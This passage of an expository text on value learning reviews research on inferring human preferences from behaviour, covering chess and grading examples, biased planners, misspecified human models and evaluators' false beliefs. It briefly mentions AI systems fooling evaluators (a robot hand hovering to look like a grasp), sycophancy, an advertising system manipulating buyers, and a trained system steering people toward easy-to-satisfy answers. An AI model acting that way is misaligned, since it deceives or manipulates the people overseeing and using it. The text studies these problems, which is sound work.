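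Developers can still use tacit judgment for part of the check that Lamparth and colleagues propose when a feature has no name. They can't track other features without naming them, but annotators can judge whether a policy's answers have improved without naming anything. A developer could show annotators answers from policies trained before and after a correction, without saying which is which. If the annotators prefer the earlier answers, the correction probably did harm, even if nobody can say what went wrong. The check fails when annotators share the bias. People who favour agreement will prefer the more sycophantic policy, which will make the correction look like a mistake.

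## Deciding which human behaviour to discount in value learning

Annotators who favour a sycophantic policy may value agreement for its own sake, or they may not notice that the policy is agreeing with something false. Their votes look the same either way. A developer who wants to respect the value and discard the mistake has to tell them apart, which is the central problem of *value learning*, or inferring what people want from what they do, choose and say. Most of the methods described so far assume that the human judgments are sound and that the model may learn the wrong thing from them. In value learning, the evidence is human behaviour, and the model should ignore whatever part of it comes from error, ignorance, inattention or manipulation.

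### A lost game of chess

Suppose Ana is playing chess. She takes a pawn, leaves her queen where a distant bishop can capture it, and loses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two things. Her reward is what she wants. Her *planner* turns any reward into behaviour, and contains all her skill, habits and biases:

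planner(reward) = behaviour.

Several pairs produce Ana's moves.

| What Ana wants | How she chooses moves | What an assistant would do for her |
|---|---|---|
| To win | Sensibly, but she overlooks distant bishops | Warn her about the bishop |
| To lose | As if she wanted the opposite, and she overlooks distant bishops | Help her lose |
| Nothing | By habit, whatever she wants | Nothing |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | Perfectly | Let her repeat them |
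| To avoid exactly the moves she makes | As badly as possible | Stop her |

Ana letting her nephew win would also explain one game, but watching her play other people could rule that out. The five pairs in the table predict the same moves in every possible game. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward fits any behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. Their result holds even if the learner knows what the person would do in every situation. A new pair of answers supplied the missing equation in the accuracy-and-length example, but no further observation of Ana can supply one here.

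Most of these explanations are silly, and the natural response is to prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour, so no pair of planner and reward can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The last three rows of the table need only that program and a few extra lines, so they are close to the minimum length. The second row is the first with two minus signs added, so the two are about equally simple.

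The sensible explanation is probably longer than the silly ones, because it has to record which moves were mistakes and how bad they were. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation takes a single character. But they find that favouring the simplest explanation still fails when simplicity includes running time as well as length.

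They conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake, because it cannot learn these from observing behaviour. They compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The same reasoning applies to annotators who choose longer answers. They may like length, or they may want accuracy and take length as a sign of it, and a developer cannot determine from their choices alone, however many there are, whether to set b = 0.

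### Learning what counts as a mistake

Almost anyone watching the game would say that Ana blundered. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree in such judgments, and infer that they must share normative assumptions. A developer could borrow these assumptions. But agreement is easiest in chess, where the aim is clear. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Slovic and Tversky asked people about a well-known puzzle over risky choices. Participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

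A system might be able to learn people's biases from a few modest assumptions. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate a person's planner, then inferred the reward by working backwards through the network. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and tested two versions, each with a further assumption. In one, the network learned from 7,000 tasks for which it was given the true reward. In the other, it started as a copy of an optimal planner, on the assumption that people are roughly competent.

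They tested this on twelve kinds of simulated demonstrator moving around a grid. Six followed their own plans exactly, although most planned badly, for instance by being short-sighted or overconfident. The other six planned in the same ways but acted partly at random. The table shows how much of the available reward an optimal planner collected when it used the inferred reward, averaged over each group of six.

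| Treatment of the demonstrator | Without randomness | With randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 87% | 47% |
| Assumed to choose better actions more often | 75% | 85% |
| Planner learned, some rewards known | 87% | 92% |
| Planner learned, starting from optimal | 87% | 86% |
| Planner learned, neither assumption | 3% | 3% |
| Assumed near-optimal, exact calculation | 96% | 48% |

The version without either assumption inferred almost worthless rewards but was the best at predicting behaviour. It predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions on new grids, compared with 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner. In practice, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies, a model can predict people well and still be wrong about what they want.

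The last row replaces the neural network with an exact planning calculation. For demonstrators without randomness, this calculation beat learning even though its assumption was slightly wrong, because the network only approximated planning. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend a compromise between learning everything and assuming a particular bias. They used no human demonstrators, and a real person may have different biases in different tasks.

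### How much a wrong model distorts the reward

Correcting for the wrong bias can make a system badly wrong about what a person wants. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A system that instead assumes the student overvalues immediate pleasures might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

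Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a nearly correct model of a person gives a nearly correct reward. In the worst case it does not. They construct people whose behaviour differs very slightly from the model but leads to a very large error. The construction is contrived, since it alters behaviour at exactly the actions the learner happens to observe. Under further assumptions they prove a reassuring bound:

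expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average gap between modelled and actual behaviour,

where the gap is a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. The positive number c comes from an assumption that behaviour responds steadily to reward. For example, making chocolate more rewarding should never lead someone who already prefers it to switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues admit that some simple navigation problems break this assumption.

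The researchers also recorded ten people flying a simulated lunar lander. The pilots did not allow enough for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed they flew well inferred their intended landing spots inaccurately. This error shrank steadily as the researchers made the learner's model of the pilot more like the real pilots.

Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure error on a scale where 0 means that two rewards rank all courses of action identically and 1 means that they rank them in reverse. They reject the distance between the rewards' numbers as a measure because a tiny reward for winning and a tiny reward for losing are numerically close but lead to opposite behaviour. On their scale, the standard models of behaviour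 cannot guarantee an error below 0.5 if they are even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future or how actions lead to outcomes.

Suppose Ana values a point next week at 0.95 of a point now. A deal that pays 950 points now and costs 1,000 next week is worth nothing to her, so she accepts it half the time. A learner that assumes 0.96 might infer from her indifference that the deal pays 960 now. At her real discount rate, this inferred reward makes the deal appear to be worth 10 points. If everything else she cares about is worth a point or two, an assistant will arrange such deals before doing anything she values. A smaller error in the discount rate has the same effect if the deal is larger.

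The two results are compatible. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, which rules out adding deals that leave behaviour unchanged. Their experiments also involved inferring a single unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is still included. Ruling out irrelevant features is one such restriction, so it could make value learning more robust as well as more accurate.

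Misjudging how randomly a person acts is a harmless modelling error, because it only rescales the inferred reward and leaves its rankings unchanged. Biases can even be informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a rational person avoids a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which one is. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. A learner that knows about the optimism should use this behaviour rather than discard it.

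### Approval based on a false belief

People are sometimes mistaken about what they are judging. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand hovered between the camera and a ball, and evaluators approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting the approval as a judgment of what the evaluators believed had happened. The learner would then treat the approval as evidence that grasping is good, not that hovering is.

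Their model gives each feature a weight, which is how much the evaluator cares about it, and two strengths:

- true value = sum of (actual strength of each feature × its weight)
- evaluator's score = sum of (strength she believes it has × its weight).

Lang and Forré illustrate this with computer code. Suppose an evaluator gives 3 points to a sound program and 3 points to a working program with a security flaw that she misses. Let w be the weight on working and v the weight on the flaw. If the learner takes both scores at face value, then w = 3 and w + v = 3, so v = 0 and the flaw appears harmless. If the learner knows that she missed the flaw, it can infer only that w = 3, and v could be anything, even positive. If she then notices such a flaw in another working program and gives it −2, then w + v = −2, so v = −5 and the learner can mark down the flawed program that she approved.

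Some mistaken evaluations therefore don't need correcting. But the evaluator must notice each relevant feature in at least one example, and her beliefs about the examples must vary in enough independent ways to separate the features' weights.

An invariance can make up for missing evidence. In another of their examples, a hand presses a button on a two-by-two grid, and the evaluator sees the grid only from below. A reward could give a bonus for pressing in one arrangement and an equal penalty for pressing in its upside-down mirror image. The evaluator cannot tell these arrangements apart, so the bonus and penalty cancel in her score and the learner cannot detect either. Requiring the reward to ignore the scene's orientation removes the problem.

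To do all this, the learner has to know which features the evaluator uses, how strongly each is present in any behaviour, and how strongly she believes it to be present. Lang and Forré concede that nobody has an explicit list of a person's features, and suggest using the internal activations of a capable AI model instead. This works in principle if some weighted combination of the activations matches each human feature, and Lang and Forré point to sparse autoencoders as a reason to think such combinations exist. Nobody has to find or name the combinations, so the suggestion suits tacit judgment well.

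Representing her beliefs is harder, because the model must also leave out whatever she fails to notice. Lang and Forré suggest asking it to think like a typical human evaluator, but say it is unclear whether this would change its internal activations in the right way. A model with thousands of activations might also need thousands of suitably varied examples, whereas the four features in their coding example need only four. They report no experiments on this proposal.

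### Differences that nobody examined

Annotators may also hold no belief about a feature because they never looked at it. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, separates two reasons why people might split evenly between two answers. The answers may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that takes effort to see. Xing writes the log-odds of preferring one answer as

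η + β × Δ,

where Δ is how much better that answer would seem after careful thought, β is how much attention the comparison received, and η covers habits such as favouring the first answer. The usual Bradley-Terry model sets η to 0 and gives every comparison the same β. If β is zero, the votes contain no evidence about Δ at all. A feature that nobody examined is therefore an open question, and a developer should not treat it as irrelevant.

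Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most people are right about every pair. Suppose A is the best of three answers, B the second best and C the worst. The difference between B and C is obvious, so 88% choose B. The advantages of A are subtle, so only 60% choose it over B and 60% over C. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, fitting Bradley-Terry scores gives about 1.1 to B, 1.0 to A and 0 to C. The fitted model ranks B first although a majority preferred A to B. More votes of the same kind would make the scores more precise but would not correct the ranking.

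A developer cannot use votes to separate attention from value, just as Merker and colleagues could not use demonstrations to do so. Low attention also increases the number of votes needed to determine which answer is better. Even if the developer knows β and no habits interfere, that number grows as 1/(βΔ)² when the signal is weak, so halving attention roughly quadruples it.

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 votes between chatbots on Chatbot Arena. If each chatbot had one underlying score, the log-odds would add up consistently around any loop of comparisons. They do not in the three-answer example, where A's small lead over B and B's large lead over C should give A a very large lead over C. On Xing's measure, inconsistencies made up 4.2% of the pattern in the votes, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance. The excess is statistically significant but small, and Xing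 acknowledges that pooling different voters and questions could also produce it.

Response times might help to separate close calls from hidden differences. In a perceptual task, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the two were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Response times contained a little information about the size of the gap, more than individual choices, which contained almost none. But the bars were in plain view. An annotator who overlooks a false claim in a fluent answer may take as long as one comparing two equally good answers, in which case timing would not help.

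Xing's argument points to a risk in tie training. A developer who labels every even split as a tie would teach the reward model to ignore exactly the differences that annotators find hardest to see.

### When the learner changes the behaviour

A system that learns from behaviour can also influence it. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of an advertising system that manipulates people into buying a product, then concludes from the purchases that they like it. In their terms, the purchases fit two explanations equally well. Either the person has a new reward and an intact planner, or she has her old reward and the system has overridden her planner.

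The danger remains even when an assistant correctly identifies someone's mistakes. If it knows that Ana wants to win and often blunders, it can win more games for her by choosing all her moves. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their framework has no concept of self-determination that would count against this. A developer would have to add that Ana wants to play the game herself, which the assistant may never learn from her moves alone.

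### Asking the person

People can help in several of the ways described earlier. Ana may be unable to say that she overlooks distant bishops, but she will probably recognise the mistake at once when someone shows her the capture. Such admissions provide cases where the reward is known, which one version of Shah and colleagues' method needs.

A counterpart to the counterfactual edit would be to set up the same position again and point out the bishop to Ana. If she now saves her queen, she had overlooked the threat, but if she still takes the pawn, she may have intended to sacrifice the queen. Similarly, a developer could point out a false claim to annotators who preferred the answer containing it, then ask them to choose again.

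Judgments of equivalence become more trustworthy in the same way. If someone says "I don't mind which" after noticing how two options differ, her answer is good evidence for an exclusion, but it means little if she hasn't noticed the difference.

Ana could also reject a proposed explanation, as reviewers reject features found inside a model. She would immediately dismiss "you were trying to lose", for example. I would trust a rejection more when the explanation is absurd than when it is unflattering. An annotator who is told "you chose this answer because it agreed with you" has a motive to deny it even if it is true, and the evidence on introspection suggests she might not know whether it is.

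The theorem still applies, because Ana's answers are behaviour too. Someone who wanted to lose and always said the opposite of what she meant would give the same replies. A developer has to assume that people mostly answer sincerely, and that they judge better once they have seen what they missed. These assumptions are still normative, but they are much easier to accept than a complete list of human biases. They are weakest when the system being trained also chooses what to point out, because it could steer people towards the answers that are easiest for it to satisfy.
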